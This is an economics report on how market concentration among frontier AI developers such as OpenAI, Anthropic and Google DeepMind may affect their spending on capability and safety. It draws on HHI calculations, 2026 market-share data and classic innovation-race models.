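# Does market concentration among frontier AI developers speed or slow investment in capability and safety?

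## What do concentration, research spending and safety investment mean here?

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether firms with few rivals spend more or less on research than firms with many. The question now applies to frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest capability available. There are only a handful of these labs, and they do research both to make their models more capable and to make them less likely to cause harm. A change in the number or strength of their rivals could raise both kinds of spending, lower both, or raise one and lower the other.

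The market may well become more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among the leading developers of large language models, but also economies of scale that may concentrate the market later. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain that training a model has a large one-time cost while serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as the customer base grows. They thought concentration could help or harm safety. Competition might push a producer to release products sooner and invest less in safety research, so a producer with few rivals may take more account of the accidents and misuse its models could cause. But its customers have few alternatives, so Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to enforce quality standards, including for safety.

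### Market concentration and the HHI

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms. If four labs have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Two labs with half the market each give an HHI of 5,000, and a monopoly gives the maximum of 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the four-lab market, with 40 percent of sales, contributes more than half of the HHI.

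Competition authorities use the index to screen mergers. According to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), US agencies generally consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points moderately concentrated and a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. A merger of firms with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* points, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. If the two smallest labs in the example merged, the HHI would rise to 3,400, an increase of 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points, or four times the 100-point threshold.

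Measured concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. Vipra and Korinek found a tendency towards natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several) for the most capable models, and intense competition among models behind the frontier. An HHI for frontier models alone will therefore be higher than one for all language models. The HHI also depends on how market share is measured. Vipra and Korinek used visits to chatbot websites and company valuations as of July 2023. A lab that sells mainly to businesses, whose software calls the model directly, would look smaller by website visits than by revenue. Neither visits nor revenue shows who has the chips to train the next model, and access to those chips arguably matters most for research.

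### Fewer labs, a longer lead or weaker price competition

"More concentrated" can mean at least three different things when people apply it to AI:

- **Fewer labs.** A lab merges with another, runs out of money or stops trying to reach the frontier.
- **A longer lead for the first lab.** The number of labs stays the same, but the best model moves further ahead of the next best. The HHI need not change, at least until customers start to switch.
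- **Weaker price competition.** The labs remain as numerous and as closely matched as before, but they undercut each other less, for instance because their products have become more specialised and customers no longer see them as interchangeable.

The HHI depends on the number of labs and how unequal their market shares are. It does not show whether the leader is a month or a year ahead, and two labs with equal shares score 5,000 points whether they are in a price war or quietly keeping prices high.

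These distinctions matter because each kind of concentration can affect research differently. *Innovation and Competitive Pressure* (Vives, 2008) analyses theoretical models of firms that spend money to lower their production costs, and its results hold across a range of market structures. Adding firms tends to reduce what each firm spends on lowering costs, while making their products closer substitutes raises it, provided that average demand for the products does not shrink. Both changes are ordinarily called "more competition". Intuitively, a firm with more rivals sells fewer units, so it gains less from a saving on each one, but when products are close substitutes, a small cost advantage can win a firm many customers.

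Vives's result about the number of firms concerns spending per firm, and total industry spending can move in the opposite direction. If the number of labs rose from four to eight and each lab cut its research budget by a third, total spending would rise by a third. Labs would probably spend some of that money repeating each other's experiments.

The size of the first lab's lead is another separate variable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a development speed at every date, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a gap can open and close while the number of firms stays at two. Theories of innovation incentives, which need their own treatment, bear on whether a long lead gives a lab room to slow down or removes its reason to hurry.

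A merger leaves fewer labs and also gives the merged lab more chips and staff. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates these two changes in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms has different effects from giving each firm more resources.

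### The level of spending, its share and the pace of progress

Economists often compare research effort across firms by R&D intensity, which is a firm's research and development spending as a share of its sales. (For a country, the European Commission notes, the term means R&D as a percentage of gross domestic product.) Among US companies that performed or funded R&D in 2023, intensity was 5.1 percent across all industries and 25.8 percent for makers of semiconductors and other electronic products, according to *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

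R&D intensity is a poor guide for young companies whose sales grow fast, because it can fall while research spending rises. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on research in a year when it has $8 billion in sales. Its R&D intensity is 125 percent. If it spends $15 billion the next year and sales reach $30 billion, its intensity drops to 50 percent, although its research spending rose by half.

Three quantities are also easy to confuse within the research budget: how much a lab spends on safety, what share of its resources that represents, and how fast safety knowledge grows. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, illustrates the difference with a model of labs that divide their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity they run) between customers, capability research and safety research. The shares must sum to one,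 so a larger share for one use means a smaller share for another. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for any real lab.

In this scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of capability progress. For safety, Gan assumes that half of baseline learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute devoted to safety. The table applies these assumptions to a lab whose safety share falls from 5 to 4 percent over one year.

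| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute (units) | 100 | 400 |
| Capability research: share | 50% | 50% |
| Capability research: compute | 50 | 200 |
| Pace of progress at a given level of capability | 1 | 2 |
| Safety research: share | 5% | 4% |
| Safety research: compute | 5 | 16 |
| Pace of safety learning | 1 | 0.95 |

The lab has more than tripled its safety compute, but safety's share of compute has fallen. Safety learning has slowed by about 5 percent, while capability research has doubled its pace. Safety learning slows because Gan assumes it depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. This makes sense if bigger systems need proportionally more safety work. If the safety problem has a roughly fixed size, the amount is the better measure, and the lab has done well. A claim that competition "reduces safety investment" needs to specify whether it is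 about the amount or the share.

A lab's pace of capability progress also need not change in proportion to the share it gives to capability research. When a lab in Gan's scenario halves that share from 50 to 25 percent, the takeoff period lengthens only from 18 to 22.1 months, partly because the slower lab has more chips installed when it reaches each later stage.

### Capability investment and safety investment

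Capability investment is the money, compute and staff that go into making models more capable. The final training run of a released model is the best-known part of this investment but usually a small share of it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only about 10 percent of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Two much smaller Chinese developers also spent most of their R&D compute budgets on other work. Over twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million, about 23 percent of it on final training runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12 percent of it on final training runs. These totals cover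 all research compute, including any used for safety, which Denain and Wu do not report separately.

Safety investment is the money, compute, staff and time that go into making models less likely to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists many examples. Developers remove hazardous material from training data, train models to resist attempts to get around their restrictions, and look for signs of deception in a model's internal computations. They also test for dangerous capabilities before release and filter the model's inputs and outputs.

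Much safety investment does not resemble research spending. Filters need extra compute for as long as a model is in service, so they are an operating cost. Testing takes time, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, a developer that delays a release to test more risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. That loss would not appear in a safety budget, although it may well be the largest cost of caution.

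Some work is both capability and safety research, which makes its cost hard to divide between the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models both helpful and harmless, and a model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a way to train models to withhold dangerous detail in proportion to the severity of the risk, while rewarding indirect help and safer alternatives. The method is meant partly to reduce harm and partly to avoid needless refusals, which often irritate paying customers.

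Training an AI model to act as its developers intend, known as alignment, can count as safety investment against one danger and contribute to another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Fine-grained control over a model's behaviour also helps a malicious person who gets hold of it.

Any published figure for safety's share of research therefore depends on how someone classified the work. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blogger had a language model sort 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title into safety, capabilities or other. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily. The blogger acknowledged that the company's product teams might have begun to publish more, which would lower the share without any cut in safety work. The blogger thought the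 biggest flaw was counting every publication equally, whether it took a week or a year.

One way to deal with the overlap between capability and safety research is to ask whether a lab would do the work for commercial reasons alone. Labs have a business motive to train models that follow instructions and do not embarrass their customers. They have much less motive to work on rare disasters whose victims are mostly not customers, and the effect of competition is most uncertain for this second kind of work.

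### Externalities and first-mover advantage

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) define the externality from an unsafe AI model as *D* − *L*, where *D* is the social harm and *L* is the liability the firm has to pay. If the harm is $100 billion and the liability is $20 billion, the firm's calculation leaves out the $80 billion that falls on others. Benefits can be external too. When customers gain more from a model than they pay for it, the developer undercounts the benefit and might release the model too late rather than too early. In the paper's analysis of a monopolist, the two errors cancel when *L* = *D* / (1 + *C*), where *C* is the customers' gain for each dollar of the firm's profit. If customers gain as much as the firm does, the firm keeps half of the benefit, so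 it should bear half of the harm.

If a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, a lab that goes faster also endangers its rivals. Gan calls the danger to rivals, which the lab ignores, the hazard externality. With three identical labs, each one takes into account only a third of the hazard its speed adds to the industry, and that hazard doesn't include harm to the rest of the world.

First-mover advantage is the lasting gain in customers or progress that comes from releasing or arriving first. In the two-firm model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that releases a safe product one period before its rival keeps a market share *k* of more than one half after the rival enters, and the rival gets the rest. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect such an advantage in AI. User data improve the model, a better model helps to program its successor, and customers who have built their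 work around one system find it hard to switch.

The advantage is not assured. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, noted that late entrants can free-ride on a pioneer's investments and wait for uncertainty about the technology and the market to resolve. Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First Mover Advantage* adds that technological leadership is hard to keep when progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to leapfrog the pioneer. That description fits AI fairly well, unless a lead in AI speeds up the leader's own research enough to outweigh those extra chances. We cannot tell from the spending figures how cheaply a follower can catch up. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers who learn from the frontier can skip many experiments and should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not.

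The advantage of releasing first differs from the advantage of developing a capability first. A lab that gains customers by releasing early has a reason to shorten its testing. If the advantage goes to whichever lab first develops a particular capability, even without releasing it, labs are tempted to move chips and staff from safety research to capability research.

This leaves two questions about frontier labs, which may have different answers. Does concentration, in any of its three senses, speed up or slow down improvements in model capability? And does it raise or lower what the labs invest in safety, in absolute terms and as a share of their resources?

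## How concentrated is frontier AI development at the end of 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead frontier AI at the end of 2026. Meta and SpaceXAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded as xAI, are trying to catch up. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba trail the leaders by some months but make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number of capable developers has grown quickly since 2023, but businesses now do most of their AI spending with two labs, and nearly all the labs depend on the same few suppliers of chips and data centres.

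### Developers at the economic frontier

The case that the market is competitive rests largely on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) tracks the "AI Economic Frontier", meaning the best performance available at each price. The OECD's economists score each language model's quality using common benchmarks and compare that score with the model's price per token (a word or part of a word). A model is on the frontier if no other model offers the same or better quality for less. Suppose model A scores 90 and costs $10 per million tokens, B scores 80 and costs $2, and C scores 75 and costs $3. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not because B is both better and cheaper.

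The number of developers at this frontier rose from two to eight in three years, and the newcomers include Chinese firms. Developers stay there for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 to 47, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent.

The count of eight developers on the economic frontier is better evidence of price competition than of how many firms could build the most capable model. In the example, B is on the frontier because it is cheap, although it is clearly worse than A. Selling a slightly weaker model at a low price is a natural strategy for a developer that is some months behind.

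An older comparison gives a rough idea of how long a lead in capability lasts. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 20 months after GPT-4's release, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 in blind comparisons by users, according to *Concentrating Intelligence*, and several of these models were free to download. OpenAI had a better model by then too, but it had only a 55 percent chance of beating Google's best on a given request.

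Open-weight models have gained usage faster than revenue. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found in its report on business spending, *2026* (2026), that their share of usage rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year while their share of spending stayed at 4 percent. If both figures cover the same market, customers pay five or six times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open-weight ones. Many customers evidently think closed models' lead of a few months is worth the higher price, at least for some of their work.

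### Who sells to businesses

Sales are much more concentrated than the number of developers suggests. Menlo Ventures estimates each developer's share of what businesses spend on calling models from their own software through an application programming interface (API). From 2025 to 2026, Anthropic's share rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. These three shares alone give an HHI of 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 for 2026, up from 2,770 for 2025 and more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

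Other measures produce a different order. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) uses card and bill payments by US businesses that are customers of Ramp, a payments company. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports a survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

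| | Share of business API spending (Menlo Ventures) | Firms that pay the lab, October (Kharazian) | Firms that use the lab's agent platform as their main one, August (Marshall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 55% | 44.8% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 40.6% | 33% |
| Google | 9% | not given | 24% |
| SpaceXAI | not given | 6.3% | not given |

The payments data are probably the least biased of the three, because they record what firms bought rather than what they told a pollster. However, they count customers, not dollars, and a firm that pays two labs appears twice. The lead also shifts from month to month. In August, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that Ramp's figures were moving towards OpenAI. In October, SpaceXAI gained 2.2 percentage points, Anthropic gained 1.1 and OpenAI stayed level. Kharazian expects a three-way race. None of the three measures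 covers consumers' use of chatbots, paid or free.

### Customers with several providers

Large companies rarely rely on one lab. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites a survey of 100 executives at very large companies. In January 2026, 81 percent of them said their firm was using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68 percent in mid-2025. JPMorgan built its internal AI portal so that it could switch between outside models. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's after its own tests showed that different models were best at different legal tasks.

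Ramp's figures are consistent with this. In October, 56.8 percent of its customers paid for AI, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, which is about half of those that paid for AI.

Firms seldom drop a provider altogether. In a 2025 survey, only 11 percent of business teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. Costa concludes that customers treat the labs' models as complements, each good at something different, and expects this to last. Costa acknowledges a weakness in the surveys, which is that the investors who publish them hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI.

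Market shares changed a great deal even though few teams switched providers, so the low switching rate is weak evidence that customers are locked in. Anthropic's share of business spending rose from 24 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, over roughly the same period. A firm that already has contracts with three labs can send most of its new work to a different one without cancelling anything. A small number of buyers can also move the whole market, since Kharazian found that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

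### Why the market could narrow

Economies of scale in training favour labs with many customers. Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also describe economies of scope. The same model can edit prose and find errors in code, and adapting it to a new field costs much less than the initial training, so a lab can spread the initial cost over many kinds of work. A lab that serves only one industry is therefore at a disadvantage.

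Rising training costs reduce the number of labs that a market of a given size can support. Suppose the industry has $120 billion a year left after paying to run its models, and each lab must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six labs. If the $120 billion doubles while the cost of staying at the frontier triples to $60 billion per lab, the market can support only four.

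Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had been roughly tripling every year, and they could not tell whether the market would keep up. In 2026 the market grew faster than that. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $177 billion on AI, excluding model development, up from $33 billion a year earlier, and that the frontier labs' share rose from 50 to 69 percent. These figures imply that the labs' business revenue rose from about $17 billion to $122 billion. This growth may not last. Spending by Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65 percent in October, or about 22 percent annualized. If training costs kept tripling while revenue grew at that rate, some labs would have to merge, find a richer owner or leave the frontier.

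Korinek and Vipra also describe two feedback loops that could favour the leader. In one, more users generate more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. They think this matters less than it did for search engines or social networks, because user data is not the main source of improvement. The returns to extra data may also diminish so fast that lagging firms gain more from it. In the other, a lab with a better model can use it to build the next one sooner, so its lead grows unless further progress becomes too difficult too quickly. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help would leave every rival behind.

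Anthropic seems to be counting on this research loop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as a plan to automate AI research and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. There is no clear sign yet that any lab is gaining a lasting lead. Labs have stayed at the economic frontier only briefly, which suggests that none is, but the OECD's data stop in April 2026, and a lab could have a large private lead before it released anything.

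Leading labs also have an advantage in hiring, because researchers want to work where the most compute is. A new lab has to pay a premium to hire them away.

### Suppliers that own parts of their customers

Chips and cloud computing are far more concentrated than models. The OECD puts Nvidia's 2023 share of the market for GPUs, the chips on which most labs train their models, at 90 percent. That share alone gives an HHI of 8,100. Three companies held 74 percent of the cloud market in the same year. These figures are old, and Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to gather more recent data from over 13,000 public documents about AI companies. They calculate an HHI from the number of documented ties each company has, such as supply contracts and investments, and get 540 for chips and computing and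 360 for models. Both numbers are low because they are based on relationships rather than sales, so only the comparison between them is informative.

Growth in the number of labs can add to their suppliers' power. Renting computing power is a cheaper way for a new lab to enter the market than building data centres, but it makes each entrant another customer of the same chip and cloud companies. These companies gain when more labs bid for their capacity, so they have a good reason to finance new labs, which they do. An HHI for models would then fall even as every lab became more dependent on the same suppliers.

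Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, is an example of how close these ties can be. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent. Their Anthropic shares carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the co-founders casts 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board.

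Amazon and Google have influence over Anthropic through contracts. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages more than $27 billion a year, a fixed cost that Anthropic can cover only with very large sales. The share of its revenue that came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026. All three companies keep a fee on these sales and also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's.

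Stakes in rivals, such as Google's in Anthropic, could weaken competition a little. If Google won a contract that would have earned Anthropic $100 million in profit, Google would lose about $13 million through its stake, along with some cloud revenue. Its incentive to compete would still be strong, but weaker than if the firms were unconnected.

OpenAI has several such backers. According to press reports in Cen and colleagues' data, Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion, and as of February 2026 Nvidia was close to investing roughly $20 billion. Amazon has agreed to invest billions too, according to Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships. Jing worries that Nvidia could favour labs it holds shares in when chips are scarce, though there is no public evidence that it has. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to sell shares to the public in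 2027. Google DeepMind does not need outside investors, because its parent company, Alphabet, supplies its chips and can pay for its research.

In the most important merger of 2026, Musk's rocket company SpaceX absorbed xAI early in the year, giving the lab a rich parent company. The lab's new name, SpaceXAI, was reported in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX went public in June and finished buying the coding startup Cursor for $60 billion in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Parekh describes talks about a further merger with Tesla, Musk's car company. SpaceX also sells computing power to Anthropic, in a deal that Jing values at $45 billion, so one of SpaceXAI's main rivals is now one of its parent's largest customers.

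### Contested oligopoly or duopoly in formation?

We think "contested oligopoly" is the better description, although a duopoly is plausible in sales to businesses. The xAI merger did not reduce the number of labs, and it gave a weaker lab much more money. The best model still appears to have only a short lead over the next best. Prices are harder to judge. According to Kharazian, the average price per million tokens fell by 21 percent in a single month, but this may partly reflect customers choosing cheaper models. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* describes Anthropic refusing discounts to customers who have used up the tokens they bought, which would be hard to do in a price war. OpenAI has responded by being more flexible.

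The strongest evidence for a duopoly is that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 percent of business API spending. But Google lost more than half its share in a year, and a share lost that fast can presumably be regained. Google and SpaceX can also afford to stay at the frontier for years while selling little, unlike the third- and fourth-placed firms in most industries. The suppliers' position looks more durable than any lab's. If AI-assisted research starts to give one lab a lasting lead, the first sign would probably be that its models stay at the frontier longer. Market shares would change later, because customers with several contracts would move their work gradually.

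## Does a monopolist or a competitor have the stronger reason to innovate?

A firm's reason to innovate depends mostly on what it would earn if it did not. A monopolist that nobody can challenge gains less from an invention than a firm in a competitive market would, because it already earns good profits. But the monopolist gains more if it could lose its market to a rival that invents first. Frontier labs fit neither description exactly, since several are racing at once and none can be sure of winning. Much of the theory since the 1970s deals with such races.

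### Schumpeter on profits and size

Joseph Schumpeter made the case for large firms in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In a perfectly competitive market, many small firms sell the same product and none can influence its price, so the price falls to the cost of production and firms have nothing left to pay for research. A firm will therefore invest in an invention only if it expects to charge more than cost for some time afterwards. Schumpeter accepted that prices above cost are wasteful at any given moment, but he thought faster progress could more than make up for the waste.

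Schumpeter also thought big firms were better placed to do research, partly because they can use an improvement on more units. A method that saves $1 per unit is worth $1 million a year to a firm that sells a million units and $10 million to a firm that sells ten million, provided that neither can license the method or grow quickly. He also believed that large established firms could pay for research more easily, but Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers this argument much less important now that venture capital is available. Frontier AI is a partial exception, because Anthropic and OpenAI reached the frontier as start-ups but with a great deal of money from much larger technology companies.

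The monopolies Schumpeter defended were temporary. He expected an innovator to enjoy its profits only until another innovator displaced it, a process he called creative destruction.

### Arrow and the replacement effect

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, found that monopoly weakens the reason to invent. To illustrate his argument, suppose demand is *P* = 100 − *Q*, where *P* is the price and *Q* is the number of units customers buy. Each unit costs 80 to make, and an invention would cut the cost to 70.

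Before the invention, an unthreatened monopolist's most profitable price is 90. It sells 10 units, earns 10 on each and makes a profit of 100. With the lower cost, its most profitable price is 85, so it sells 15 units, earns 15 on each and makes 225. The invention is worth 225 − 100 = 125 to the monopolist.

In a competitive market the price is 80, customers buy 20 units and producers make no profit. An inventor who patents a method that cuts the unit cost to 70 can charge producers a royalty of 10 per unit. Their cost is then 70 + 10 = 80, so price and quantity stay the same, and the inventor collects 200. The inventor can't charge more than 10 per unit, because the producers would go back to the old method.

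The invention is therefore worth 200 in the competitive market and 125 to the monopolist. The monopolist ends up with the higher profit, 225, but it would have earned 100 of that without the invention. The economist Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect, because a monopolist that innovates partly replaces itself.

Arrow proved that competition gives a stronger incentive than monopoly to make a cost reduction of any size. The gap is simplest when the invention is "drastic", meaning that the inventor's most profitable price is below the old cost. In the example, that happens when the new cost is below 60. If the cost fell to 50, the inventor would charge 75 and earn 625 in either market. The monopolist would gain only 525, because it would give up its old profit of 100.

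Even the competitive incentive is too small from society's point of view. With a cost of 50, the price falls from 80 to 75, which is worth another 112.5 to customers, none of which goes to the inventor. Arrow also expected private firms to invest too little in research, mainly because research is risky and knowledge leaks. He accepted that a monopolist might keep more of the benefit of its own discoveries, but that advantage has to outweigh the old profits the monopolist gives up.

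Arrow's result covers inventions that make an existing product cheaper. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert's (2006) survey of the theory, explains that new products are harder to analyse. In a model by Greenstein and Ramey (1998), a monopolist gains more from a new product than a newcomer would, because it can sell the new version to customers who will pay a high price and the old version to everyone else. AI labs do something similar when they offer several models at different prices. Gilbert finds that the competitor again has the stronger reason to innovate if the new product makes the old one obsolete. In AI, new models do this fairly often at the top of the range, but less often among cheap models for routine work.

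### A monopolist that could lose its market

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. Gilbert and Newbery dropped that assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent by spending on research, and whoever spends more is certain to win it.

In the earlier example, the invention cuts the cost from 80 to 70. If the newcomer wins the patent, it can price just under 80, take the whole market and earn 200, while the monopolist, whose cost is still 80, earns nothing. If the monopolist wins the patent, it earns 225. Winning is therefore worth 225 to the monopolist and 200 to the newcomer, so the monopolist will outbid the newcomer.

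Tirole called this difference of 25 the efficiency effect. One firm that controls both technologies can charge 85, while a firm that faces competition from the old technology can't go above 80. The monopolist has the advantage even if the loser still earns a profit. If both firms stayed in the market and competed by choosing how much to produce, the monopolist would have about 214 at stake and the newcomer about 178.

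The table repeats the calculation for a tiny invention and a drastic one. The middle column gives the incentive for both a firm in a competitive market and a newcomer challenging the monopolist, since neither has existing profits to lose.

| New unit cost (old cost 80) | Monopolist that nobody threatens | Competitive firm or newcomer | Monopolist that would otherwise lose the market |
|---|---|---|---|
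| 79 | 10.25 | 20 | 110.25 |
| 70 | 125 | 200 | 225 |
| 50 | 525 | 625 | 625 |

The threat of losing the market to a rival matters most for small improvements. A monopolist that would gain only 10.25 from a slightly better method has more than ten times the incentive to develop it if a rival could otherwise use it to take the market. The efficiency effect disappears for drastic inventions, because whichever firm wins earns the same monopoly profit.

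According to Gilbert, the result assumes that the firm that spends more is almost certain to win the patent, that the patent blocks every other way into the market, that the monopolist faces no competition in the old technology, and that the winner cannot sell the patent. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the result depends on this last assumption. If a newcomer with the patent could sell it to the monopolist for 210, both firms would prefer the sale, since the newcomer would earn only 200 by using the patent itself and the monopolist would earn nothing without it. Winning the patent would then be worth 210 to the newcomer and would also save the monopolist 210, so the firm that can do the research more cheaply would win.

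The result also weakens when the incumbent already has competitors. Vickers (1985) found that a newcomer has the stronger incentive to bid for a small improvement when it faces an oligopoly (a market with a few sellers) rather than a monopolist. Frontier AI is closer to this case, since no lab has a monopoly to defend.

### Uncertain invention

Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) assumes that extra research spending raises a firm's chance of success in each period but does not guarantee it. Contrary to Gilbert and Newbery, she found that the incumbent invests less than the challenger and wins the patent less than half of the time, so monopolies should be less persistent than their analysis suggested.

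The drastic invention in the table is worth about 525 to the incumbent if the challenger is very unlikely to succeed soon, because the incumbent would mostly be replacing its own profits, and the full 625 if the challenger is almost certain to succeed. It is worth 625 to the challenger in both cases, so the incumbent never has the stronger reason to hurry and usually has a weaker one.

With the smaller invention, which cuts the cost to 70, either firm may invest more. The incumbent's stake rises from 125 when the challenger poses no threat to 225 when the challenger is about to succeed, while the challenger's stake stays at 200. Reinganum showed that the incumbent still invests less for some inventions that are not drastic. But Gilbert notes that if the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to find plausible numbers for which the incumbent invests more than twice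 as much as the challenger.

Leading labs are probably less secure than the monopolist in Arrow's model. Because rivals match a new model within months, a lab that held back a successor to protect sales of its current model would soon lose many of those sales anyway. The replacement effect would grow if rivals fell far behind or left the market. In Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, which models a series of inventions instead of one, each winner holds a monopoly only until a challenger overthrows it.

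### More firms in the race

An R&D race is a contest in which the first firm to succeed takes most of the reward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, analysed a race between identical firms. Each makes a single investment at the start, which sets its chance of success per unit of time, and the first to succeed wins the prize. With more firms in the race, each invests less, but the invention arrives sooner because the extra attempts more than make up for the smaller investments.

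A simpler contest shows why. Suppose the prize is 100 and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If two firms spend 25 each, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of 50 − 25 = 25. Neither firm can do better by changing only its own spending. Raising it to 30 would increase the firm's chance of winning to 54.5 percent, which is worth 4.5 more but costs 5 more. Cutting it to 20 would save 5 but reduce the firm's expected winnings by 5.6.

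With *n* firms, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*², which is 25 for two firms, 22.2 for three and 16 for five. Each extra rival lowers a firm's chance of winning for any given amount it spends, so every firm spends less, but total spending rises from 50 to 66.7 to 80.

Loury's result about spending per firm depends on the assumption that each firm makes a one-off payment for research. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that a firm pays continuously until somebody wins, and found that each firm then spends at a faster rate when it has more rivals. With more rivals, the race is likely to end sooner, so a firm expects to pay for a shorter time and a faster rate adds less to its total cost.

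The table compares the simple contest with an illustration of continuous spending. The prize is again 100, and a firm has to quadruple its yearly spending to double its yearly success rate. (A firm that spends *x* a year succeeds at a rate of √*x*/10 a year, and the calculation ignores interest.)

| | 2 firms | 3 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off spending: each firm | 25 | 22.2 | 16 |
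| One-off spending: all firms | 50 | 66.7 | 80 |
| Continuous spending: each firm, per year | 11.1 | 16 | 19.8 |
| Continuous spending: all firms, per year | 22.2 | 48 | 98.8 |
| Continuous spending: average wait for the invention | 18 months | 10 months | 5.4 months |
| Continuous spending: all firms, whole race | 33.3 | 40 | 44.4 |

When firms spend continuously, each firm spends faster if it has more rivals, but its total spending falls (16.7, 13.3 and 8.9) because the race is shorter. A forecast that "each lab will spend more" can therefore be right about annual budgets even if each lab spends less in total to reach a given milestone.

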